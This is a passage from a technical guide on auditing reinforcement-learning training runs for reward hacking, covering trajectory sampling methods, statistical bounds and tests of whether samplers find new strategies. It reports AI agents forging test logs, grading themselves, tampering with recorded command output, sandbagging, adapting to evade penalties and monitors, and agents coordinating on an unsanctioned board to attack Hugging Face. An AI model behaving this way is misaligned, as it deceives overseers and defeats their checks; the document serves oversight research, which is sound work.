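Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from reinforcement learning in which the reward is learned rather than written by hand. A teacher compares short clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the teacher's preferences, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores. The teacher's time is scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to choose the most useful clips.

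Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained several reward models on different samples of the teacher's answers and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. They compared this method with choosing pairs at random on simulated robots and Atari games, with a program giving the answers. Choosing by disagreement made the trained agent worse on some tasks, and they called the method a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation on these mixed results, found that the benefit depended strongly on the environment and the task.

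The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues asked them all at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies repeated endlessly. This is a reason for auditors to keep reading new trajectories as the agent changes, even if the first selection was good.

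Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested several selection methods on a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. Their teachers were programs with access to the true reward. Some answered perfectly, while others made mistakes 10% of the time, skipped questions, declared ties or gave more weight to the end of a clip. The researchers compared these ways of choosing pairs of clips:

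- Uniform sampling chose pairs at random.
- Disagreement chose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models differed most.
- Entropy chose pairs for which a single model's prediction was closest to 50–50.
- Coverage used greedy k-center selection to spread the choices out.
- Two hybrids first kept the pairs with the highest disagreement or entropy, then applied k-center selection to those.

Over ten runs, the agent learned to walk better with disagreement and entropy sampling than with the other methods, including the hybrids. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer. When the teacher could declare ties, the uncertain pairs produced more of them, but the agent still learned more from those pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest that these pairs gave the reward model more information.

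These results don't settle which method an audit should use, because the experiment measured success by the trained agent's return, its total reward under the true objective. Suppose one sampler shows the teacher three strange ways of walking and another shows none, but both produce equally good walkers. The two would tie in this experiment, but the first would be more useful for an audit. A rare strategy also has little effect on the average return, whether or not the teacher sees it. The coverage method was also handicapped by comparing raw lists of the robot's positions and movements. Two clips of the same gait could look far apart just because they started at different points in a stride.

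Return can even be a poor measure of the reward model. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained agents from recorded data after replacing every reward with the same constant. On one dataset from a running robot, the agent scored 3,984, compared with 4,096 when trained with the true rewards. They therefore focused on five tasks where a meaningless reward clearly worsened performance. The table gives average returns over three runs, on a scale where 100 matches training with the true reward and 0 matches random behaviour.

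| Task | Random choice | Disagreement, separate models | Disagreement, one model with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Disagreement among separately trained models beat random choice on four of the five tasks, although the paper's text reports that it did so on all five. Dropout produces several predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it, and disagreement among those predictions beat random choice only on the small maze. If this carries over to language-model judges, a panel of different judges should be more useful than one judge asked repeatedly, but three runs per task are too few to be confident in these results.

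### Results on language models

More recent work has applied such methods to language models, with mixed results. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the better response in each pair. Their active method picked the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. This method did not consistently outperform choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

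The active method helped most clearly with a small model that sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs. Oh and colleagues think random pairs did well elsewhere because the current model's responses already varied enough for it to learn from them. They did not test any diversity method.

Other studies suggest that the result depends on what the method selects for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that earlier methods, which favour responses likely to be good, did worse than random choice for training reward models. Methods that selected pairs with a large gap in quality did better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from a new way of choosing uncertain pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) observes that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. In simulated control tasks, *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing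 uncertain clips, and concluded that the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered much more.

All these studies measured how well a model learned from the chosen examples. Random choice is hard to beat on that measure because ordinary examples are useful for training. Auditors learn much less from their hundredth ordinary run, so they have more to gain from non-random selection.

A fair test of disagreement sampling also has to account for difficulty, because judges often disagree about hard cases and a sampler might succeed merely by choosing them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes comparing the selected examples with a random group of the same size, and with a group that has the same distribution of average scores but wasn't chosen for disagreement. Its pilot includes only the random comparison. Auditors could run the full version by reading 50 trajectories from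 each group and counting the hacks.

### A signal from users

A targeted signal can come from users' reactions instead of the judge that gives the reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. Language-model judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether the assistant's behavior had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The judges explained each failure, and the researchers used language models to cluster the explanations into common themes.

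The judges found failures without a list of what to look for. In one conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do such work. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. In a third, it ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer of further help, which looked harmless in any one reply but annoyed the user. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the failures.

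Sheahan showed that the clusters reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that the method detects real patterns, though most of these differences were already public. More capable judges also did better at the task, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. That test contained more problem conversations than ordinary traffic does, so it is weak evidence of precision when failures are rare.

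A twofold increase would help human readers only modestly. With 200 reads, doubling the prevalence of forged logs in the invented example would raise the chance of including at least one from 18% to 33%. OpenAI could use a weak signal because models, not people, reviewed millions of conversations. The signal also misses failures that please the user, and it can catch problems by luck. In one case, it flagged a possible romance scam because the messages that the user wanted to send to someone else expressed distress.

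The signal is useful for an audit because it doesn't depend on the training judge. A coding agent in training has no users, but developers can look for later consequences that the judge never saw. In the invented example, they could rerun the project's tests on the submitted code and send the auditors every run that got full marks from the judge but failed the tests. This would expose many forged logs even if nobody had thought to look for them, but it would miss those where the code happened to work.

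### The case for targeting and the case for novelty

The argument for targeting is that harm concentrates where reward is high. Lyu and colleagues found that which hack spreads first depends partly on how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Training is unlikely to reinforce an unusual behaviour that never earns reward, so reading the most isolated trajectories can use up the audit budget on oddities that would have disappeared anyway.

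The argument for novelty sampling is that targeted signals inherit the judge's errors. When Oh and colleagues trained models with a weak judge, some won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Auditors who relied on that judge's scores would have seen improvement. Selecting the highest-reward outputs would still have reached the bad ones, but if most outputs scored well, auditors could not have used the scores to decide which to read. Novelty scoring doesn't depend on the judge, but it misses differences that its features don't capture.

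Targeting works best when a hack already gets rewarded and honest work seldom scores as high, while novelty sampling works best when the hack hasn't been rewarded yet or all the judges miss it. Auditors who don't know which situation they face have good reason to use both.

### Filtering, then diversifying

A targeted signal can be combined with diversity by filtering on the signal first and then choosing a varied set from what remains. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed such methods for asking a teacher ten questions at a time. Picking the ten most informative questions separately tends to produce near-duplicates. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, explain that the algorithm can't learn from one answer before choosing the next question in the same batch, so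 similar questions waste the teacher's time. Choosing for variety alone also wastes time on questions whose answers teach the algorithm little.

The most successful method in the earlier paper, successive elimination, works as follows:

1. Keep the 200 questions with the most informative expected answers.
2. Find the two most similar questions among those left.
3. Delete the less informative of the two.
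4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten questions remain.

Successive elimination always keeps the most informative question, because it never deletes the more informative question in a pair. In a simple simulated system, it learned the teacher's preferences significantly faster than taking the ten most informative questions. It clearly outperformed the other batch methods on only two of the five robotics and control tasks. In the later paper, a method based on a determinantal point process performed best.

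This seems to conflict with *B-Pref*, where adding coverage to uncertainty did not help, but the distance measure may explain the difference. Bıyık and Sadigh compared trajectories by a few meaningful features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, while *B-Pref* compared raw positions and movements. An audit that filters trajectories and then selects a diverse subset would depend just as much on good summaries and embeddings.

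Suppose that in the invented example, k-means has put the 20 forged logs in a cluster of 2,000, and that 400 members of this cluster, including all the forged logs, have full marks. Five random reads from the whole cluster have a 5% chance of including a forged log. If the auditors first remove everything without full marks, five random reads have a 23% chance. But the filter also removes every strategy that has not yet earned full marks, so diversity sampling in the second step cannot select those strategies.

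### Separate quotas

The alternative is to give each method a share of the reads. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the software that connects models to their tools, divides reads by score. For each combination of model and software, it selected 80 runs for annotation: 20 with full credit and, where enough runs existed, 20 from each of three lower bands. Each band included at least two runs of every task type where possible. The benchmark also recorded each run's chance of selection, so estimates can be corrected for the uneven sampling.

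They wanted to classify errors, so it made sense to take three-quarters of the sample from runs without full credit. An audit for reward hacking would probably reverse the proportions, but it should still include some lower-scoring runs because they can contain strategies that don't work yet.

The next table shows what quotas would do in the invented example. It assumes that 4,000 trajectories have full marks, and that a novelty score puts ten of the forged logs in a list of 210 when it works and none when it fails.

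| Where the forged logs are | 200 reads by novelty | 200 reads by reward | 100 reads by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks, high novelty | over 99% | 63% | over 99% |
| Full marks, ordinary novelty | 0% | 63% | 39% |
| Low marks, high novelty | over 99% | 0% | over 99% |
| Low marks, ordinary novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Splitting the reads substantially lowers the chance of discovery only in the second row. In exchange, the auditors have some chance of finding the strategy in three of the four situations instead of two. In the last row, they can find it only by reading trajectories drawn at random from the whole batch.

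## Dividing the reading budget and repeating the audit at each checkpoint

Every method of choosing trajectories misses something, so an audit team has to divide its reading among several methods. It also has to repeat the audit as training continues, and it can compare the results only if it follows the same steps each time.

### One checkpoint from start to finish

1. Collect the batch and save it unchanged, along with evidence that the trajectories lack, such as process logs and the exact input the judge received.
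2. Summarise and embed the actions with the same frozen summariser and encoder as before.
3. Score the batch by density difference, distance from the reviewed set, reward and disagreement between judges.
4. Draw the random reads from the whole batch, including crashed runs. Then draw each targeted quota, recording which method chose each trajectory and with what probability.
5. Remove duplicates. If two methods choose the same trajectory, read it once and count it for both.
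6. Shuffle the selection and read it without knowing which method chose what.
7. Record a strategy for every trajectory, even an honest one, with the verdict, the auditor's confidence and the steps that support it.
8. Add the trajectories to the reviewed set, except those whose verdict is still in doubt.

In the targeted quotas, auditors can also skip near-copies, such as three runs of one task with the same odd command, and read the next trajectory on the list instead. They shouldn't skip near-copies in the random reads. If six of 60 random reads show the same hack, that repetition is evidence that the hack is common.

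Shuffling matters because an auditor who knows a trajectory came from the top of a suspicious list will probably read it more carefully. A difference in hack rates between methods could then be due to how carefully the auditor read rather than to the methods themselves.

### An illustrative split of 200 reads

The table shows one way to divide the reads in the invented example. The last column gives the share of a list's logs that must be forged for its quota of reads to have a 95% chance of including at least one forged log.

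| Method | Reads | Share of forged logs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole batch | 60 | 4.9% |
| Comparison with earlier checkpoints | 80 | 3.7% |
| Distance from the reviewed set | 30 | 9.5% |
| Highest reward or judge disagreement | 30 | 9.5% |

These proportions are based on judgement rather than experiment. Group comparison gets the most reads because it did best in the tests by Zhong and colleagues, although the hacks in those tests were far more common than the forged logs. Distance gets few because it did worse than random choice in those tests when used alone. The last quota could be 20 trajectories with full marks and the ten on which the training judge and a frozen judge differ most.

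The audit needs only one of the quotas to find a forged log. If forged logs made up just 1% of every targeted list, the 200 reads together would have a 77% chance of including one, compared with 18% for 200 random reads. If the signals failed and none of the targeted lists contained any, the chance would fall to the 6% that the 60 random reads provide.

### What only the random reads can support

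The random reads, or random arm, let auditors draw conclusions about the whole batch, but they are a poor way to find a rare strategy. If hacks make up a fraction p of the batch, the chance that 60 random reads include none is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. Auditors who find no hacks in the random arm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that hacks make up less than about 5% of the batch.

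In the invented example, that statement would allow for more than 900 hacked trajectories, so it is compatible with 20 forged logs. It also covers only hacks that the auditors would recognise. If they recognise half of the hacks they read, the bound doubles to about 10%.

Pooling the random arms of ten checkpoints gives 600 reads, and finding nothing in them lowers the bound to 0.5%. This bound applies to the average prevalence over the ten checkpoints, so a strategy that was absent from the first nine could still make up nearly 5% of the tenth.

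The random arm can also show how much behaviour the auditors have yet to see. Suppose they label the strategy in each of the 60 trajectories, and three strategies appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of strategies seen once by the number of reads:

n₁ / N = 3 / 60 = 5%

The result estimates the share of trajectories in the batch that show strategies missing from the sample. To see why, let p_j be the prevalence of strategy j, and assume that each trajectory shows one strategy. The expected share belonging to strategies that N reads miss is

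Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^N

and the expected number of strategies that appear exactly once is

Σ N p_j (1 − p_j)^(N−1)

Dividing the second sum by N gives almost exactly the first.

An unseen share of 5% would be 1,000 trajectories in the invented batch. Most of them might be honest, since the calculation treats an unusual debugging method and a forged log the same way. It also doesn't show whether they belong to one strategy or 50. With a count as low as three, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 15%. The estimate also depends on how auditors label strategies, because those who divide them more finely will see more of them only once.

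"Unseen" here means missing from the 60 random reads, so auditors may already know some of those strategies from elsewhere. To estimate the share that was new to the whole reviewed set, they can count the random reads whose strategy had no earlier record and divide by 60. Two such reads would suggest about 3%.

Neither calculation is valid for a fixed list of the 200 highest-scoring trajectories. The other 19,800 had no chance of selection, so finding no hacks in the list puts no limit on how many the others contain. The Good-Turing estimate is also invalid because a diversity sampler avoids repetition. If 150 of the 200 trajectories each used a strategy that appeared only once in the list, the formula would estimate that 75% of trajectories in the batch use unseen strategies, however uniform the rest of the batch was.

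### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

Targeted reads can contribute to a prevalence estimate if the team knows each trajectory's probability of selection, π. The estimated number of trajectories with a strategy is

Σ 1/π_i

where the sum runs over the ones that the auditors found. A trajectory with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten like it. On average, the estimate is correct as long as every trajectory has some chance of selection, which the random arm guarantees.

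Suppose that in the invented example the distance quota is a random 30 of the 300 highest-scoring trajectories, and that the team draws each quota independently. A trajectory among those 300 has a 10% chance of selection through distance and a 0.3% chance through the random arm, so

π = 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.103

A forged log found there counts as about ten forged logs. A forged log that only the random arm could have chosen counts as 333, which is 1.7% of the batch, when the true figure is 0.1%. Estimates based on one or two finds can therefore be far off, and auditors should report them with a range.

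If the team reads the top 30 trajectories, each is selected with probability 1 and represents only itself. This is legitimate, but the estimate for the rest of the batch then has to come from the random arm alone.

### Dividing the reads by task family

Hacks may be much more common in one kind of task than in another. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 17 language models and 38 tasks. In the first experiment, the instructions neither requested nor explicitly forbade hacking, and each model attempted each task once, with a limit of 40 turns or one hour. An evaluator then examined the full trajectory, aided by automatic checks for agents that read hidden answers, changed the grader or hard-coded a result.

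The researchers divided the tasks into two groups. The 18 task-specific tasks required a working product, such as a faster encryption routine. The 20 research-pipeline tasks allowed claims that might leave little trace in the code, such as a written report on an experiment. Agents hacked 30.5% of the research-pipeline runs and 2.9% of the task-specific runs. Every model hacked at least three tasks, and there were 105 hacks in all. Those rates would imply about 113 hacks in a full set of 646 runs, so the count of 105 probably leaves some runs out.

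The task explained much more of the variation than the model did. One task asked the agent to build an evaluation for another model, and the task's scorer accepted whatever result that evaluation reported. Every model that ran this task graded itself. Other agents trained on the test answers or exploited a summary score that didn't penalize length.

The rates don't predict how often agents hack elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately gave the tasks weak scorers. The two groups also overlap in the kind of work they involve, since the research-pipeline tasks include speeding up a sorting routine. Auditors may do better to divide tasks by how an agent could fool the grader. In the invented example, one family could contain tasks where the agent supplies the test log, and another tasks where the developers' own software runs the tests. A forged log would help the agent only in the first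 family. If that family had 5,000 trajectories, 60 random reads within it would have a 21% chance of including a forged log, compared with 6% for 60 random reads from the whole batch.

A team that wants the most accurate estimate of overall prevalence should give each family reads in proportion to

N_h √(p_h (1 − p_h))

where N_h is the number of trajectories in the family and p_h is its expected hack rate. For two families of equal size with rates of 30.5% and 2.9%, this divides 60 random reads into 44 and 16. The ratio is less than three to one, even though one rate is ten times the other.

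Small quotas give weak bounds, though. Finding nothing in 16 reads is consistent with a prevalence of up to 17%, and with ten families of six reads each, the bound for each family would be 39%. A few broad families are therefore more useful than many narrow ones. The known hack rate also poorly predicts where an unknown strategy will appear, so each family should keep some reads even if past audits found nothing in it.

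Huang and colleagues also examined when the hacking started, using 57 trajectories from nine models. They could identify the first sign of hacking in 51 of them, at a median of 71% of the way through the run. An auditor who read only the final third of each run would miss the first sign in 21 of the 51.

### How often to audit

The split between random and targeted reads affects how soon the team will find a strategy that is becoming more common if the targeted methods miss it. If forged logs start at 0.1% of the batch and double at every checkpoint, a team that reads 200 random trajectories each time has a 95% chance of finding one by the fourth checkpoint. With only 60 random reads, the chance doesn't reach 95% until the sixth, when forged logs make up 3.2% of the batch.

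A team can also divide the same amount of reading among more audits. Suppose a strategy doubles in frequency every 100 training steps and now appears in 0.5% of trajectories. If two teams have both just finished an audit, the one that reads 100 random trajectories every 100 steps has a 63% chance of having seen the strategy, and the one that reads 200 every 200 steps has a 74% chance. A hundred steps later, the first team has done another audit and its chance is 86%, while the second team hasn't and is still at 74%. More frequent audits shorten the longest gap between audits without greatly changing the chance of discovery.

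Each audit also adds a fixed amount of work, because the team has to summarise another batch. Auditing every 100 steps or so seems reasonable early in training, since hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Extra audits make sense whenever developers change the judge, the tools or the mix of tasks, because each change can create a new way to earn reward.

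### After the first find

Once an auditor has confirmed a new strategy, the team can search for it by description. Zhong and colleagues discuss two tools for this. Docent turns a question in ordinary language into a precise rubric, then finds and counts matching behaviour across transcripts. Inspect Scout, from the AI Security Institute, scans transcripts for issues the user has defined, using scanners based on language models or text patterns. Zhong and colleagues point out that both tools require the investigator to have a behaviour in mind already, so they are useful after unsupervised discovery has found one.

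In the invented example, the rubric could be "submits a passing test log when no test command ran". Suppose the search flags 90 trajectories. If the auditors read 30 of these at random and confirm six, the flagged group contains about 18 forged logs. The number the search missed is much harder to estimate. Even if the auditors read 100 random unflagged trajectories and found no forged logs, the search could still have missed almost 600.

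The team should also search the batches saved at earlier checkpoints, which can show when the strategy began. Searching the reviewed set may turn up copies that an auditor passed as harmless. These follow-up reads should have their own budget so they don't displace the search for other strategies.

### Adding finds to a judge's instructions

Confirmed examples can also help automated judges recognise the strategy. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench. In their standard prompt, they already told the judge to look for cheating, gave it a scoring rubric and stated that changing the tests was unacceptable. They then added six actions, picked from Hodoscope's clusters in under ten minutes, with comments explaining why each was reward hacking. The table gives averages over three agents' work.

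| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Hacks caught before | Hacks caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The last two columns use a threshold at which the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest trajectories. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose by 6.5 points, but it still caught no hacks at that threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC fell by 4.1 points, and the share of hacks it caught fell by 28 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made the stronger judge focus on particular patterns and reason less broadly. The result comes from one benchmark and one set of examples, so it may not hold for other hacks, but it is a good reason to test a new prompt before relying on it.

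The Huawei Cloud team behind *SearchArt* has a fixed test for this. Whenever it adds new hacks to its automated auditor's criteria, it runs the updated auditor on past failures, deliberately difficult hacks and clean trajectories. The team keeps the update only if all of the following hold:

- It catches at least 95% of the hacks.
- It wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the clean trajectories.
- Its macro F1 is above 90%.
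- Its performance is no more than one percentage point below that of the last stable version.

If the update fails the test, the team restores the earlier version and revises the change. A rule like this would have kept the six examples out of GPT-5.4-mini's prompt. But people or language models thought of the difficult hacks in advance, so passing the test gives little information about strategies nobody has imagined.

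### How evaluators and laboratories choose transcripts

The most detailed recent account comes from an incident investigation rather than a training audit. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) explains how investigators from METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, a research group, obtained and read the transcripts.

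At first, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities involved. To check what this search had missed, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 and repeated the exercise with a larger sample, which suggested that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

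OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every transcript that mentioned the message board's location, and found 1,196. The investigators repeated the test on 100 random messages using this larger collection. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely agent for six more. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although the transcripts had gaps and so captured only a little over 90% of it.

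The first search looked for the kinds of evidence an attack should leave, yet it missed most of the activity. Discovering this required a record independent of the selected transcripts. A training audit can use the same approach. In the invented example, the auditors could use process logs to find runs that submitted a passing test log although no test program had started. They could then take a random sample of those runs and count how many their rubric search had flagged.

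The transcripts were too long and numerous for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol searched them for 12 kinds of behaviour and rated each passage from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated passages and random samples that included some from every subcategory. This combines targeted and random reading, much as a divided budget does. But METR warns that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that people struggled to check their work.

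Laboratories' system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, sometimes state a selection method too. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes one from Anthropic's February 2026 card for that model. To look for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, in a mixture that included the final model and two partly trained snapshots. If a random sample of this size contained no cases, the prevalence would be at most about 0.3%, assuming that the automated grader recognised the behaviour. That bound would apply to the mixture as a whole, so a problem confined to one snapshot could exceed 0.3% there.

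For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline sampled transcripts periodically during post-training. It used sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. This targeted selection can find unfamiliar actions if they activate a familiar concept, but it could miss a strategy that the model doesn't represent as hacking or deception.

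Automated readers from the same developer as the model they examine raise another problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic card, argues that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Having people read trajectories from the random arm is a partial check, since people are less likely to share those assumptions.

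### When one audit misleads the next

An auditor who reads a hack without recognising it can make later audits worse. If the auditor marks a forged log as harmless, for example, novelty scores and active anomaly discovery will both tend to rank copies of it lower. The record will also show that someone has reviewed this kind of behaviour, which makes a second review less likely.

This is why step 8 keeps doubtful trajectories out of the reviewed set. A second auditor could also reread 20 of the 200 without seeing the first verdicts. That would add a tenth to the reading time and give a rough idea of how often the first auditor misses something.

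In the Hugging Face investigation, some agents had learned to fake the recorded output of their own commands. An early automated search for deception should have caught this but didn't. The investigators came across examples during follow-up analysis, then ran a search specifically for tampering with transcripts, which found at least 96 cases. They estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output. METR describes the faked passages as small tests that were easy to spot. A team that finds a new strategy should therefore search again through material it has already cleared.

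Penalising a strategy causes a different problem, because the agent learns from the penalty. If developers penalise passing logs in runs with no test command, the invented agent might learn to run one trivial test before forging the log. The rubric search would then find nothing, and the strategy would seem to have disappeared. Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect when they penalised an agent's stated reasoning.

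In 2026, after pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, Anthropic modified a monitoring classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most training had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments were to stay paused until people could review them.

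Developers can also apply this kind of pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical post, cites Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during work on Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. Such exposure makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a run was honest, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

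A team needs a measure that the reward doesn't use to tell whether a penalty has removed a strategy or only changed its appearance. In the invented example, the developers could rerun the real tests on every full-mark submission from before and after the penalty was introduced. If the rubric search went from 20 matches to none but just as many full-mark submissions still failed the tests, the agent would probably have found another way to deceive the judge.

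## Testing whether the sampler would find a new strategy

If the auditors in the invented example read 200 trajectories at each of ten checkpoints and find no new strategy, they can't tell from the results alone whether there was none or the sampler missed it every time. The team can test how easily the sampler misses strategies by hiding one the team already knows about and measuring how soon the sampler selects a trajectory that uses it.

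### The held-out-strategy test

The team treats a known strategy as if nobody had ever seen it:

1. Choose a strategy with many labelled examples, such as hard-coding the expected answers.
2. Remove every example from the reviewed set, and every mention of the strategy from the judges' criteria and the summariser's prompt.
3. Repeat any tuning that relied on those examples, such as the choice of the number of clusters.
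4. Take a batch of ordinary trajectories, remove any that show the strategy, and swap in labelled examples until they reach the chosen prevalence.
5. Run the sampler and record where the first planted trajectory comes in its reading order.
6. Repeat with new random draws, then hold out each of the other known strategies in turn.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. If the team once raised the number of clusters because that separated hard-coded answers from honest work, the setting will still make hard-coding easier to find after the team removes every example of it. The earlier checkpoints used for comparison need the same cleaning so that the test imitates a strategy that has just appeared. The team can't remove everything, because the language models that summarise and judge trajectories probably learned about common hacks in their own training, so an obscure strategy makes a better test than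 a well-known one.

Testing on new tasks doesn't show whether a sampler would find new strategies. *HACKTRACE* reports an average AUROC of 0.997 for its best low-cost monitor on programming problems that were absent from the monitor's training data. But the training data contained the same kinds of shortcut as the test data, so the score shows only that the monitor works on new problems.

The labels show which trajectories the team planted, so the test needs no human reading. The team can embed the trajectories once and repeat only the later steps. To learn whether an auditor would recognise the strategy, the team needs a separate, smaller test with readers who don't know about the planting.

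### Prevalence and the number of repeats

Random reading is the standard that a sampler has to beat. With m planted trajectories in a batch of N, the average rank of the first one in random order is (N + 1)/(m + 1). For a batch of 20,000, this gives:

| Prevalence | Planted trajectories | Average rank of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 950 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 6,700 |

At 1%, 200 random reads succeed 87% of the time, so counting successes barely separates a good sampler from a mediocre one. The rank is more informative. At 0.1%, random reads succeed only 18% of the time, so a sampler can do much better, and 20 examples can form a small cluster. At 0.01%, the two planted trajectories can't form a useful cluster and add almost nothing to a density difference. The result depends heavily on which two the team plants, so each draw should use a different pair. Fifty labelled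 examples give 1,225 pairs, but because the pairs overlap, they provide less evidence than 1,225 independent tests would.

Suppose that one sampler succeeds in 60% of draws and another in 80%. The number of draws that each needs before a test can reliably tell them apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The answer is about 80 draws for each sampler. With only ten draws each, the better sampler would tie or lose 22% of the time. Zhong and colleagues ran ten trials of each method, which is enough to reveal very large differences but not one of this size.

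Running both samplers on the same draws can reduce the number of draws needed. If the weaker sampler succeeded where the stronger one failed in only 2% of draws, about 45 shared draws would be enough. Low success rates require more draws. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate, both plausible at a prevalence of 0.01%, takes about 435 draws for each sampler.

All these draws reduce uncertainty about one strategy only. With S strategies and R draws of each, the variance of the average success rate is about

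σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(SR)

where σ_b² is the variance between strategies and σ_w² is the variance between draws of the same strategy. Extra draws shrink only the second term, and the first can be large. One of the monitors in *HACKTRACE* was a language model that simply answered whether a submission took a shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.995 on problems with read-only tests, where the shortcuts were mostly hard-coded answers and special cases. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, and 98% of shortcuts did so, it was 0.672. A team that had tested only hard-coding would have thought this monitor nearly perfect.

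### Which measure to use

The rank to first hit is the number of actions a reviewer reads to find the first misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues count an action as a hit only if it is itself the misbehaviour, so a harmless action from a trajectory that misbehaves elsewhere doesn't count. They also divide the rank by the total number of actions to get the fraction inspected, but the same amount of reading then gives a smaller fraction in a larger collection, which makes the result look better. A single draw with a first hit at rank 5,000 can greatly raise the mean rank, even if dozens of other draws find a hit early. The median is safer, as is the share of draws that find a hit within the number of actions a reviewer has time to read.

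Other measures also count hits after the first. A team can measure the number of hits in the first k reads, the number of distinct strategies found per hour of reading, or the share of planted strategies that the reader finds. The invented ranking below shows how the choice of measure can decide which sampler scores best. A, B and C are planted strategies, and a dash marks an honest trajectory.

| Sampler | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
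|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | A | – | A | A | – | A | – | – | – |
| Q | – | – | – | B | – | A | – | – | C | – |

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rank to first hit | 1 | 4 |
| Hits in the first ten | 5 | 3 |
| Distinct strategies per hour, at six minutes a read | 1 | 3 |
| Share of hidden strategies found | 33% | 100% |

Sampler P scores better on the first two measures and Q on the others. Q is better for an audit because once a reader has confirmed one copy of A, a search by description can find more, while B and C would remain unknown under P. Reading time could change this conclusion. If Q favoured long runs that took 20 minutes each to read, it would find only 0.9 strategies per hour, slightly fewer than P.

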